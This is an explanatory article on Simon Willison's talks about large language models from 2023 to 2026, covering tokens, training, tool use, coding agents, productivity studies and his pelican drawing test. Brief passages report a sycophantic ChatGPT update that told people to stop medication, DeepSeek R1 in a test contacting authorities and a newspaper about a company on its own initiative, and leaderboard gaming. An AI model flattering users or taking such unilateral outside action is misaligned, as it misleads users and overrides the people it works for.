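# Simon Willison's talks on large language models, 2023 to 2026

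## The talks, their written versions and their account of what a language model is

Simon Willison is an independent programmer who co-created Django, a framework for building websites in the Python language. He now works mainly on Datasette, a tool for publishing and searching databases. Before becoming independent, he worked at a Kansas newspaper, Yahoo, The Guardian and the ticketing company Eventbrite, according to *Simon Willison*, his speaker profile from AI Engineer, which organises conferences for programmers.

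Simon Willison has given talks about large language models (LLMs) since 2023. An LLM is a program, stored as a large file of numbers, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on LLMs. The main talks are listed below, most of them taken from the index on his blog.

| Date | Event | Willison's part | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Webinar by LangChain, which makes software for building on LLMs | Participant | Prompt injection |
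| 30 July 2023 | North Bay Python | Speaker | The past few years of LLMs |
| October 2023 | AI Engineer Summit, San Francisco | Closing keynote | The conference, the past year, open questions |
| May 2024 | PyCon US, Pittsburgh | Keynote | LLMs for newcomers and for close followers |
| June 2024 | AI Engineer World's Fair | Opening keynote | Open challenges in building with LLMs |
| May 2025 | PyCon US | Three-hour workshop | Building software on LLMs |
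| June 2025 | AI Engineer World's Fair | Keynote | The past six months |
| August 2025 | Bay Area AI Security Meetup | Speaker | Prompt injection and private data |
| October 2025 | Claude Code Anonymous, San Francisco | Speaker | Benefits and dangers of unrestricted coding agents |
| May 2026 | PyCon US | Five-minute lightning talk | The past six months |
| 1 July 2026 | AI Engineer World's Fair | Host of a fireside chat | Anthropic's Claude Code team on its work |
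| 25 September 2026 | WeAreDevelopers World Congress North America, San Jose | Closing keynote | 2026 so far |
| 11 November 2026 | AI Engineer Code Summit, San Francisco | Keynote | The past twelve months |

Three of Willison's five AI Engineer talks review a period: those of October 2023, June 2025 and November 2026. In October 2023 the organisers asked him to sum up the conference and the year, and to leave the audience with questions. The June 2025 keynote covered six months instead of the planned twelve because so much had happened, and he illustrated it with the results of his informal test of new models, in which they draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The June 2024 talk filled a slot that OpenAI had pulled out of, and Willison had just under 24 hours to prepare 20 minutes. He leaves that talk out of his own list of period reviews in *LLMs annual review*. In July 2026 he mostly asked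 questions, which two Anthropic employees answered.

### How a talk becomes a text

Willison's annotated transcripts show each slide as an image with his edited words beneath it, plus links and later notes. Willison (2023) published his method on 6 August, a week after North Bay Python. He opened with a rule he had learned from Damian Conway, to spend at least ten hours preparing for every hour on stage, and a written version gets more use out of that preparation.

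Willison loads his slides as numbered images into a browser tool he built. The tool uses text recognition to read the words on each slide and suggest an image description, which screen-reading software can speak aloud to blind readers. He adds text for each slide in Markdown, a simple notation for links and formatting, and the tool turns everything into a web page. It runs in the browser and sends nothing to a server, according to The Decoder's *Get more out of your presentations with AI powered annotated slides*. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a Django developer who modelled his workflow on Willison's for a 2024 talk, used the tool for the slides and image descriptions but wrote his annotations separately.

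Willison wrote the first version of the tool in August 2023, relying heavily on ChatGPT. *Annotated Presentation Creator* describes how he redesigned it in May 2025 by giving the existing page to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a one-line request to improve the styling and make it work on phones. This cost about eleven cents. The new page stretched the slides out of shape, and OpenAI's o4-mini suggested the one-line fix.

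Some of the other texts follow the talks less closely. Nobody recorded the August 2025 security talk, so the slides and notes serve as the record. *Building software on top of Large Language Models* has annotations only for the parts of the 2025 workshop where Willison stood and talked. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) is a transcript that Willison edited, with his own highlights in bold.

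The two autumn 2026 keynotes also differ in their written versions. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) contains annotated slides and notes for the San Jose talk and was published two days after it. (The organiser's video page dates the talk to 26 September because it uses Central European time.) *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) is an essay on the main theme of the Code Summit talk. The full talk is available on video and as a transcript in AI Engineer's *Talks & reading editions* (2026).

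A reader who quotes the written version of one of these talks is quoting what Willison published, which may differ from what he said on stage. Readers can compare the two for his North Bay Python talk, because Willison (2023) also posted a bare transcript of it. In the blog version, *Catching up on the weird world of LLMs*, Willison (2023) calls language models "fractally interesting", which matches the fractal on the slide. The transcript has "practically interesting", almost certainly a software transcription error.

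The transcript and the blog differ more seriously on productivity. In the transcript, Willison calls help with writing code "a 4-5x productivity boost for me". On the blog, he limits that gain to the time he spends typing code, about a tenth of his working time. Speeding up a tenth of the work four- or fivefold lets a person do 8 or 9 percent more in a day.

The transcript, however, can't be assumed to be more accurate than the blog version. It has little more than two thousand words for a talk of about 35 minutes, which would run to five thousand at an ordinary speaking pace. It also attributes Meta's Llama to Anthropic and calls the model on Willison's laptop "Cohere Vicuna". A listener's quotation from the video, in earthli's *Simon Willison on LLMs*, has "Vicuna 7b" and includes a short sentence missing from both of Willison's versions. Whoever or whatever condensed the transcript may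 well have dropped the restriction to typing time, but only the video can confirm this.

The date of a quotation matters too. In 2023 Willison told his audience that nobody knew how to fix prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text that an application passes to it. In *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*, Rachitsky (2026) introduced an interview with Willison on 29 November 2026 and reported that Willison now thinks the problem may be solved.

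### What a language model is

Willison began the North Bay Python talk with a metaphor he credits to Alex Komoroske. In it, aliens had landed about three years earlier, handed over a USB stick and disappeared, and people had been poking at the stick ever since to find out what it does. Three years before the talk, in 2020, OpenAI had released GPT-3, the first of its models that he found really interesting.

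The metaphor suits the way people discovered what the models could do. GPT-3 had been out for nearly two years when Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), that the same model solved many more logic puzzles if its answer began with the words "Let's think step by step". But the metaphor is a poor description of where the models came from. As the timeline in the same talk shows, Google researchers published the underlying design, the Transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on it over the next three years. The models' makers know every step of the arithmetic but mostly cannot explain why the resulting numbers yield a particular answer. Willison also said that abilities emerge at certain sizes and nobody knows why. Researchers already disputed that in 2023, since all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look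 like a sudden jump.

His more practical answer was that a model is a file. Willison showed the one on his laptop, Vicuna 7B, which took up 4.2 gigabytes and contained only numbers. The "7B" means there are seven billion of them, called parameters or weights. Each had been compressed to four bits to save memory. Together they take up 3.5 gigabytes, and most of the rest is scaling factors that the compressed format also stores. To use the file, a separate program converts the input text into numbers and multiplies them by the model's numbers in large grids.

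This sounded to earthli like mystification, since any executable program could also be described as a file of opaque numbers that does things. The comparison is half right, because when an ordinary program misbehaves, people can look for the reason in the source code somebody wrote, but a model's weights were produced by training and have no such source.

Vicuna is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its file and run it. The models behind ChatGPT ran on servers their maker controlled. Willison objected to the popular label "open source" for downloadable models because most of their licences carry restrictions that the Open Source Definition does not allow. Meta's Llama 2, then the best of them, could not be used to improve other language models with its output, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence. He proposed "openly licensed"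 instead. "Open-weight" is safer still because it refers only to what people can download and implies nothing about the licence.

Willison also describes a model as a function, in the programmer's sense, that takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text. Vicuna returned "Paris" for the prompt "The capital of France is", and a very bad poem when asked for one about a sea otter getting brunch. Willison said a model does this by guessing the next word, like the iPhone keyboard that offers "breakfast" after "I enjoy eating", though the language model is vastly larger.

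He then corrected himself and said that models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. On his slide, "The dog eats the apples" takes five tokens, one per word. "The" with a capital letter is 464, while "the" with a small letter and a space in front is 262. The Spanish equivalent, "El perro come las manzanas", also has five words but takes eight tokens, because "perro" breaks into two pieces and "manzanas" into three. The designers of that tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, had English in mind. Models can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (4,000 for ChatGPT at the time, 100,000 for Anthropic's Claude 2), so a Spanish document reaches the limit sooner than its English equivalent.

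Willison said these integers range from 1 to about 30,000, but that is too low, since the token for "las" on his slide is 39,990. The tokenizer he was showing, from OpenAI's early GPT models, has 50,257 entries. He may have been thinking of the first Llama models, which Vicuna is based on and whose tokenizer has 32,000. Tokenizers number their tokens differently, so 464 means "The" only in the GPT tokenizer he showed.

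The function also does a little less than the France example suggests. For a given input it returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, and ordinary software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the usual conversion is

P(next token = *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the user or the application chooses. With *T* close to zero the highest-scoring token wins practically every time. At higher values the choice varies, which is the main reason why the same prompt can give different answers, something Willison found "completely infuriating" as a computer scientist. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the function again, over and over, until the answer is complete. This loop also makes sense of the step-by-step trick. Once the model has written down that eight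 of a juggler's sixteen balls are golf balls, that result is part of the input when it works out how many of the golf balls are blue.

Willison explains that ChatGPT holds a conversation by completing a text. The software writes the conversation as a script, which opens with a line describing a helpful assistant, continues with everything the user and the assistant have said so far, and stops just after the assistant's name. The most likely continuation is the assistant's next line. The software sends the whole script again with each new question, so a long chat means a long prompt. This kind of script is somewhat dated, because developers now train models on conversations in a fixed format, with special tokens to mark where each speaker begins. The models still reply by continuing the text.

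Training sets the values of the weights. The model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The standard measure of error is −log P(actual token), which is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2 and 4.6 if it gave it 1/100. Repeating this over terabytes of text takes months on racks of processors and costs millions of dollars.

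Most companies did not disclose which text they used, but Meta published the makeup of the training data for the first LLaMA in February 2023. The data came to nearly five terabytes, about two thirds of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wikipedia made up less than 2 percent of the data by size, but Meta deliberately gave it extra weight, so it accounted for 4.5 percent of the text processed in training. The data also included about 200,000 pirated books, and Willison likes to call the whole training process "money laundering for copyrighted data".

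After this stage, a model continues text plausibly, whether or not the result is true or useful to the person asking. In Willison's account, the next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several replies to the same question, and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers also use this training to teach models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. He granted that some complaints about overdoing it had merit, but held that the models are useless without it.

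That last part is too strong. The Vicuna team made the model he demonstrated, a usable chat model, by training LLaMA further on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, without ranking its replies. Developers commonly train a model to imitate good examples as a separate stage before the ranking. Feedback also doesn't make a model truthful. While preparing the talk, Willison asked Claude 2 about the Kojima paper, and it answered confidently but wrongly that researchers at DeepMind had published it in 2021.

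Another training stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has become standard since then. In his review of the year, Willison (2025) traced it to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024 and reported that nearly every other major developer had followed. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of intermediate steps without being asked. This stage is the main reason the comparison with a phone keyboard is now less accurate. A model still produces one token at a time, but its weights now reflect which sequences of tokens ended in a right answer as well as which ones people tend to write. Code suits this training especially well because a program can run it and check the result.

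## Using and building with language models: from search tools to coding agents

A language model on its own only returns text. To look something up or run a calculation, it needs another program that does the work and feeds the result back. Willison showed a small program like this at North Bay Python in 2023. It followed a pattern called ReAct (for "reason" and "act"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues had published in 2022. Programmers call this tool use, and the coding agents of 2026 still work this way.

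His example question was what England shares borders with. The program sent it to the model with a couple of dozen lines of English instructions, which listed the available actions (a Wikipedia search, a calculator and a search of his blog) and told the model to work in a loop. Willison shows what happened next:

1. **Thought:** the model wrote that it should list England's neighbours.
2. **Action:** it wrote "wikipedia: England".
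3. **Pause:** it wrote "PAUSE" and stopped.
4. **Observation:** Willison's program found the action line, ran the search and gave the model the result, which mentioned land borders with Wales and Scotland.
5. **Answer:** the model, now continuing a longer text, wrote that England borders Wales and Scotland.

The model could probably have answered from its training data, but its instructions were to use Wikipedia whenever it could. A programmer can add almost any other action by writing a function and describing it in English, which Willison called "a little terrifying". He also disliked having to develop the instructions by trying different wordings until one worked and hoping it would keep working.

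The Wikipedia search is also a simple case of retrieval augmented generation, or RAG. Willison explained that a chatbot can answer questions about someone's own documents if a program searches them, pastes the relevant extracts into the prompt and asks the model to answer from those. Many people who wanted such a chatbot assumed they had to train a model on their documents. The search can use keywords or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists (OpenAI's had 1,536 numbers each), so a search for "my happy puppy" can find "my fun-loving hound". The hard part was choosing the extracts, because the question, the extracts and the answer all had to fit into 4,000 or 8,000 tokens.

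Retrieval could also fail after a successful search. Willison connected ChatGPT to a Datasette database and asked it for a table of ten releases, meaning releases of his software. ChatGPT wrote a correct query and the database returned the right rows, but some columns were so long that the result exceeded the token limit. ChatGPT then filled the table with music albums, including *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Willison called this a "show-stopper bug" and had no convincing solution. Invented version numbers would have been harder to spot than album titles.

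Willison described Code Interpreter, a mode of ChatGPT that wrote Python code and ran it, as a workaround for hallucination, since code that calls an invented function fails when it runs. In one example, he asked it to zoom in on a fractal four more times and save each image, and the code hit a 60-second time limit. Without any help from him, ChatGPT read the error, tried again at a lower resolution, failed again, and succeeded on the third attempt. But code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. When Willison asked GPT-4 for a script that would check file sizes ten at a time, it wrote one that checked them all at once.

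### The open questions of October 2023

In his closing keynote at the AI Engineer Summit, Willison asked questions that came from these experiences. He said anyone could build a RAG demonstration quickly, but nobody knew which methods would work reliably across different kinds of data. He wanted to call Code Interpreter a "coding intern", and during a cab ride he had used his phone to have it start building a database in C. Code Interpreter ran on OpenAI's servers, and to let a model run code on his own machine he wanted a sandbox, which limits the damage a program can do. He had only a working hypothesis about how to build one. According to AI Engineer's write-up, he also asked how small a model could be and still be a useful "calculator for words", since a model that works on text supplied to it does not need to know every French king.

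His "money laundering" complaint about training also raised the question of whether developers could train a useful model entirely on public-domain or openly licensed text. The pirated books in LLaMA's data came from Books3, a collection Meta named in its own paper, and the comedian Sarah Silverman was already suing Meta and OpenAI. US courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted text without permission is legal. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their models, though the judge in the Meta case said such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware had ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the judge noted that the tool was not generative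 AI. Authors and news publishers have also sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and in 2025 a judicial panel combined those cases before one New York court.

### From imitation to coding agents

In *Imitation Intelligence, my keynote for PyCon US 2024*, Willison (2024) proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "imitation intelligence". His main example was a riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "he's my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Riley Goodside, who is known for testing models with odd prompts, changed the riddle to say that the surgeon was "emphatically male" and the boy's father. GPT-4o still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Willison concluded that models do not plan or solve puzzles and only imitate what they have seen.

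The riddle shows how strongly a familiar text can mislead a model, but it doesn't show that models can only imitate. In the same talk, Willison described a model calculating 352 times the population of France. It looked up the population, 68.4 million, passed the multiplication to a calculator and got 24,076,800,000. He put "decide" in quotation marks when describing this, but the model did choose the right steps in the right order. The word "imitation" fits even less well for later models, which were trained with verifiable rewards.

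His account of how to build with models has lasted better. He called prompt engineering a "giant bag of dumb tricks", including RAG and tools, and said that "agents" were just models calling tools in a loop. A basic version took about 100 lines of Python. He also showed how much a person could add to the loop. He gave Code Interpreter a file of line segments that made up the outline of Adirondack Park in New York State, and asked for a single shape. It drew a triangle. After he complained, it got the eastern edge right but covered the rest of the map in scribbles. He then suggested sorting the segments first, and that worked. It all took about three and a half minutes. Unlike the fractal code, the first two attempts ran without errors, so it took someone who knew the park's shape to see that they were wrong.

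In his May 2025 workshop, Willison called tool use the most important technique for building interesting applications on LLMs. He had added it to his own command-line software only the night before, after working towards it for nearly two years. Tools had also changed his view of RAG. Older RAG systems searched once and then answered, so a poor search meant a poor answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could read the first results and search again, which he considered better. He did not expect models that accept longer prompts to make retrieval unnecessary, because people would always have more data than would fit.

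A coding agent applies the same loop to software. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, a lightning talk at PyCon US 2026, Willison (2026) said that these agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work" in November 2025, and that he could now use them every day without spending most of his time fixing their mistakes. He credited the improvement to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had spent most of 2025 training their models on code with checkable results, especially for use in their own agents, Codex and Claude Code.

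Willison offered this as a practitioner's judgement and gave no measurements. Usefulness can change suddenly even if the models improve more gradually. Suppose a job has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about 35 percent of such jobs, while one that does so 98 percent of the time finishes about 82 percent. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

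Willison admitted that he got carried away with the new agents. Over the winter holidays he had what he called a short bout of "LLM psychosis" and started several wildly ambitious projects. One was an implementation of JavaScript in Python, which he described as buggy, slow and insecure, and which nobody needed. He has since quietly retired quite a few of the others. Something similar may be happening across the software market. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites work by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications in software marketplaces but no corresponding rise in total use.

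### How much time the tools save

The fourfold to fivefold gain that Willison reported in 2023 applied only to typing code, about a tenth of his work. If a task takes up a share *p* of the working day and a tool makes it *s* times faster, then

share of total time saved = *p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *p* = 0.1, a fourfold gain saves 7.5 percent and a fivefold gain saves 8 percent, or 36 to 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. Even a tool that typed instantly could save only 10 percent. Larger savings require handing over other parts of the job, such as testing and debugging, as people now do with agents.

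Most of Willison's later claims are about how language models affect which projects he attempts. For the 2024 keynote, he built a counter that ticked up on screen whenever he said "AI". He had a working prototype after six minutes and spent another 20 polishing it. He said he would never have built it if it had taken half a day, so by his account the model added 26 minutes of work rather than saving him time.

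One of the best-known controlled studies of AI-assisted programming found that AI slowed developers down. Willison (2025) discussed this trial by METR, a non-profit research institute, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

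Willison first blamed a steep learning curve, since 56 percent of the developers had never used Cursor, the main tool in the trial. Nate Rush, one of the study's authors, replied that some earlier studies had found gains among people who had no more experience with their tools, so inexperience alone could not explain the difference. Willison accepted that there were probably several causes, but how well the developers already knew their code stood out to him. That would also explain why his experience was so different. Many of his examples are small new programs that use unfamiliar libraries or languages, where a model can save a lot of looking up.

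METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero change. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

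The best evidence on agents in 2026 comes from Microsoft, where Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva studied tens of thousands of engineers from January to April (*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, 2026). Those who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes) than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise. These engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the figure measures the added effect of command-line agents. But they chose whether to use the agents, so cause and effect are harder to separate than in a randomised trial, and a merged change may be worth very little. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments that found an effect of similar size. The 4,867 developers in them completed 26 percent more tasks with AI assistance,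 and the less experienced gained most.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers reported a median speed-up of three times and a median increase in the value of their work of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

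Measuring productivity by the amount of code also inflates the gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, the gain could be far less than eightfold. The studies are also hard to combine. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, of which a typical study uses five.

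### Skill, slop and review

Willison has argued since 2023 that anyone can get an answer from a model but using one well is hard. His specific advice doesn't always last. His 2023 instructions for the tool loop included a worked example, and he said then that examples were always a good idea. In July 2026 Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team told him that removing examples had improved results with the latest models, and that the team had cut its standing instructions to those models by 80 percent. Willison replied that this "kind of breaks my prompting model a little bit".

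Willison's early rules about checking the output were strict. *Making Large Language Models Work For You* (Nielsen, 2023) describes two from a talk at WordCamp US. He would not publish anything that took longer to read than it had taken him to write, and he would not commit code unless he could understand and explain every line. In the 2024 keynote he adopted a new word, "slop", for unwanted AI-generated content, and told the audience not to publish it. He repeated the rule about code and added that people should share their prompts so others could learn from them.

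In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that by May 2026 he was no longer keeping to his rule about code and had stopped reviewing every line his agents wrote, even for production software. He had always separated professional work with agents from "vibe coding", in which people ignore the code and only care whether the result seems to work. He still considered vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people depend on, and he felt guilty that his own work was drifting towards it.

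His defence was that managers don't read every line written by other teams either. They read the documentation, use the software and look inside when something breaks. But he acknowledged that Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worried about "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a risky practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each time an agent got something right without supervision, he became more likely to trust it later when it got something wrong.

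Two months later he asked the Claude Code team whether a human reviewed every line of their production code, and they said no. Cat Wu said that Claude Tag, an agent that works in the team's Slack channels, now landed 65 percent of her product engineering team's pull requests. That figure counts changes, not the effort behind them. She said Claude Code was still better for the most complex tasks. A named person has to approve changes to the most critical parts of the product, while an automated reviewer checks everything and is increasingly the only reviewer for the outer layers.

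Wu said this had taken more than six months. The team began by having people review everything, and stopped only for files where the automated reviewer was catching every issue. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of tests for future versions of the reviewer. This partly answers Willison's worry, because the team records its failures as well as getting used to its successes. But the team can only check the reviewer against issues that somebody has found, and Wu gave no figures for how many it misses.

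On 22 August, Willison (2026) wrote in *Notes* that the main skill, more generally, is being able to tell an agent confidently what to change and then confidently verify that it has done so. He added that reading every line was one way to verify a change but had never been the most effective. Tests are the obvious alternative, but they can miss errors. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. On 24 September, Willison wrote that he was increasingly convinced coding agents make software engineering even harder, because getting the most out of them takes "extraordinary discipline and knowledge".

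## Judging new models by asking for a pelican on a bicycle

By mid-2025, it was hard for anyone building on language models to keep up with the options. In *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, his keynote at the AI Engineer World's Fair that June, Willison counted 30 releases in six months that a professional should at least have tried. In his June 2024 keynote, he could still describe the field by reference to a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been well ahead of everything else for about a year before rivals caught up.

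In 2025, Willison said he didn't like benchmark numbers and was beginning to lose trust in the leaderboards. The best known was the Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, get replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That April, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters, which was not the version it released. The Arena's operators changed their rules and said, in a statement that Willison quoted on his blog, that Meta should have made this clearer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version that could reach the top.

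### A drawing written as code

Willison's own test started as a joke. He gives every model the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and looks at the result. SVG is a text format that describes the shapes in a picture with code, so a model that only writes text can still draw.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the pelican in April 2025, it set up a canvas 800 units wide and 500 high and placed two wheels of radius 70 with their centres at (250, 400) and (550, 400). SVG measures vertical positions from the top, so the wheels reach down to 470, just above the ground line at 480. The frame, pedals and bird have to fit these coordinates too, and the model has to work out every position without seeing the picture.

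Willison told his audience that most people can't draw a bicycle from memory because they forget how the frame's triangles fit together. Pelicans are also hard to draw, and they are the wrong shape for cycling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew one bicycle on top of another, which he thought kind of worked.

A good drawing suggests that a model knows what the parts look like and can keep many coordinates consistent. It is weak evidence of anything else, and the same keynote described several faults that the pelican test would not have revealed. One ChatGPT update was so flattering that it called a user's "shit on a stick" business idea genius, and it told people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI first tried to fix this by changing the model's standing instructions, removing a line about matching the user's vibe and adding one against sycophantic flattery. It then withdrew the update.

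Willison had also tried a version of SnitchBench, a test by the programmer Theo Browne. He showed DeepSeek R1 evidence of wrongdoing at a company, told it to act boldly on its values and gave it a simulated email tool. The model reported the company to the authorities and tipped off the Wall Street Journal.

### The 2025 ranking

Willison had about 30 drawings to compare for the talk and said he was too lazy to do it himself. He automated it the night before:

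1. He had Claude write a web page that showed two drawings side by side.
2. His screenshot tool, shot-scraper, saved an image of the page for each pair.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini looked at each image, picked the better pelican riding a bicycle and gave a reason.
4. He converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

On stage, Willison gave round numbers of 30 drawings and 500 match-ups. His annotated version has 34 drawings and 560 match-ups. Those figures are consistent, since 34 drawings make 34 × 33 / 2 = 561 pairs and he left out one match that the judge called a draw. Thirty drawings would make only 435 pairs. The judging cost 18 cents, or about a thirtieth of a cent per match.

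In the Elo system, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. If drawing A has rating *R*ᴀ and drawing B has rating *R*ʙ, then A's expected score is

*E*ᴀ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ) / 400))

and after the match

new *R*ᴀ = *R*ᴀ + *K* × (*S*ᴀ − *E*ᴀ)

where *S*ᴀ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose A has 1,500 points, B has 1,600 and *K* is 32, a common choice. A's expected score is 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and B drops to 1,579.5. If A loses, it gives up only 11.5.

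The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system for chess players, whose strength changes over the years, so it gives recent games more weight. Drawings don't change, but if two start level and each beats the other once, the later winner still ends up about three points ahead. Nearly every drawing had met every other exactly once, so Willison could have counted wins instead. *Ranking Unraveled*, by Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, also lists inconsistent results among the problems with using Elo to rank language models.

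The judge preferred the Gemini 2.5 Pro drawings. Willison thought its judgement was pretty good, but admitted that he had "cheaped out" and should probably have used a better model. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and some of the drawings came from OpenAI's models. Willison had asked it to give its choice before its reason. Because a model writes its answer in order, the reasons he found so illustrative may have come too late to affect the choice.

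The main weakness, which a better judge wouldn't fix, is that most models had only one drawing in the contest. The same prompt gives a different picture each time. More matches between the same 34 pictures can show which one the judge picks most often, but not whether a picture is typical of what its model draws.

### Cheaper drawings and smaller models

Willison drew firmer conclusions about prices. In March 2025, "a bit of a crap pelican" from OpenAI's o1-pro cost him 88 cents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a much better one for about 4.5 cents. GPT-3 Davinci, the best model available three years earlier, had cost $60 per million tokens. OpenAI's cheapest model now cost 10 cents per million input tokens and was far more capable. He said prices overall had fallen by a factor of more than 500.

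The cost of a drawing also depends on how many tokens the model produces. GPT-6.2 Astra's pelican at maximum effort cost 88.71 cents in November 2026, according to Willison (2026), almost exactly the same as o1-pro's. Astra costs $40 per million output tokens and o1-pro cost $600, so Astra must have produced about 22,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 1,500 for o1-pro. Newer models can write at great length before they answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its maximum setting, used 128,000 tokens, which cost $1.28, without producing a drawing.

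In the June 2025 talk, Willison was most excited about how small a capable model could be. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which he considered as good as GPT-4, had 405 billion parameters. Even at four bits each, they would fill about 200 gigabytes, and his laptop had 64 gigabytes of memory. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, which had 70 billion parameters and, by Meta's account, the same capabilities. It ran on his laptop but left no memory for other programs. A month later the French company Mistral released Mistral Small 3, which had 24 billion parameters and which Mistral claimed matched Llama 3.3. It needed about 20 gigabytes, so he could run it with his browser and code editor open.

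Both comparisons came from the companies that made the models, which is awkward because Willison began the talk by distrusting benchmark numbers. Two claims of "about as good" in a row can also hide a real loss in quality, since small differences can add up. But Willison had some experience of his own to go on. The models he ran on his laptop eight months earlier had been "kind of rubbish", and now he had used Mistral Small for half a flight, until it drained the battery.

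### Training for the test

A pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in the keynote at Google's I/O conference on 20 May 2025, as Willison (2025) noticed the same day. Alexander Chen had made it with Gemini's help, using a JavaScript animation library. People at Google evidently knew about Willison's test, though the pelican wasn't an answer to his prompt and doesn't show that Google trained for the test. Willison ended his June talk by saying that he would have to switch to something else.

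People kept asking Willison how he knew that AI companies weren't training their models to draw pelicans on bicycles. He replied in November 2025 in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* His main argument was that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican, he would try other animals on other vehicles, and much worse results would reveal that the company had trained for the test. The best models' pelicans also still looked "laughably awful", so any such training was going badly. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had denied that the company optimised for SVG art. Willison added that all he had ever wanted was a great drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and that tricking several companies into cheating might get him one.

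Five days later, Gemini 3 Pro drew a pelican that Willison called excellent. In *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (2025), he introduced a harder prompt for a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, with a large pouch and visible feathers, clearly pedalling a bicycle with spokes and a correct frame. These details give the viewer a checklist, which the original prompt doesn't. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all missed what he considered the crucial detail, that the California brown pelican is not brown. He planned to use this version from then on, but most of the pelicans he published in 2026 came from the old prompt.

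Other people extended the test too. Robert Glaser let models look at their own drawings and try again. Most models adjusted details but kept the original composition, much as Willison had found in a similar experiment. Willison also reported that Tom Gally tested nine models on 30 prompts of the same form, with other subjects and actions.

In February 2026 Google's Jeff Dean promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with a video of animated drawings, including a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle doing a skateboard trick. In his post about the model, Willison reminded readers of his November warning. The video exposed a gap in that warning, since a company that had trained its model to draw all sorts of animals on all sorts of vehicles would pass his check. The model would arguably deserve to pass, because it would be better at drawing them.

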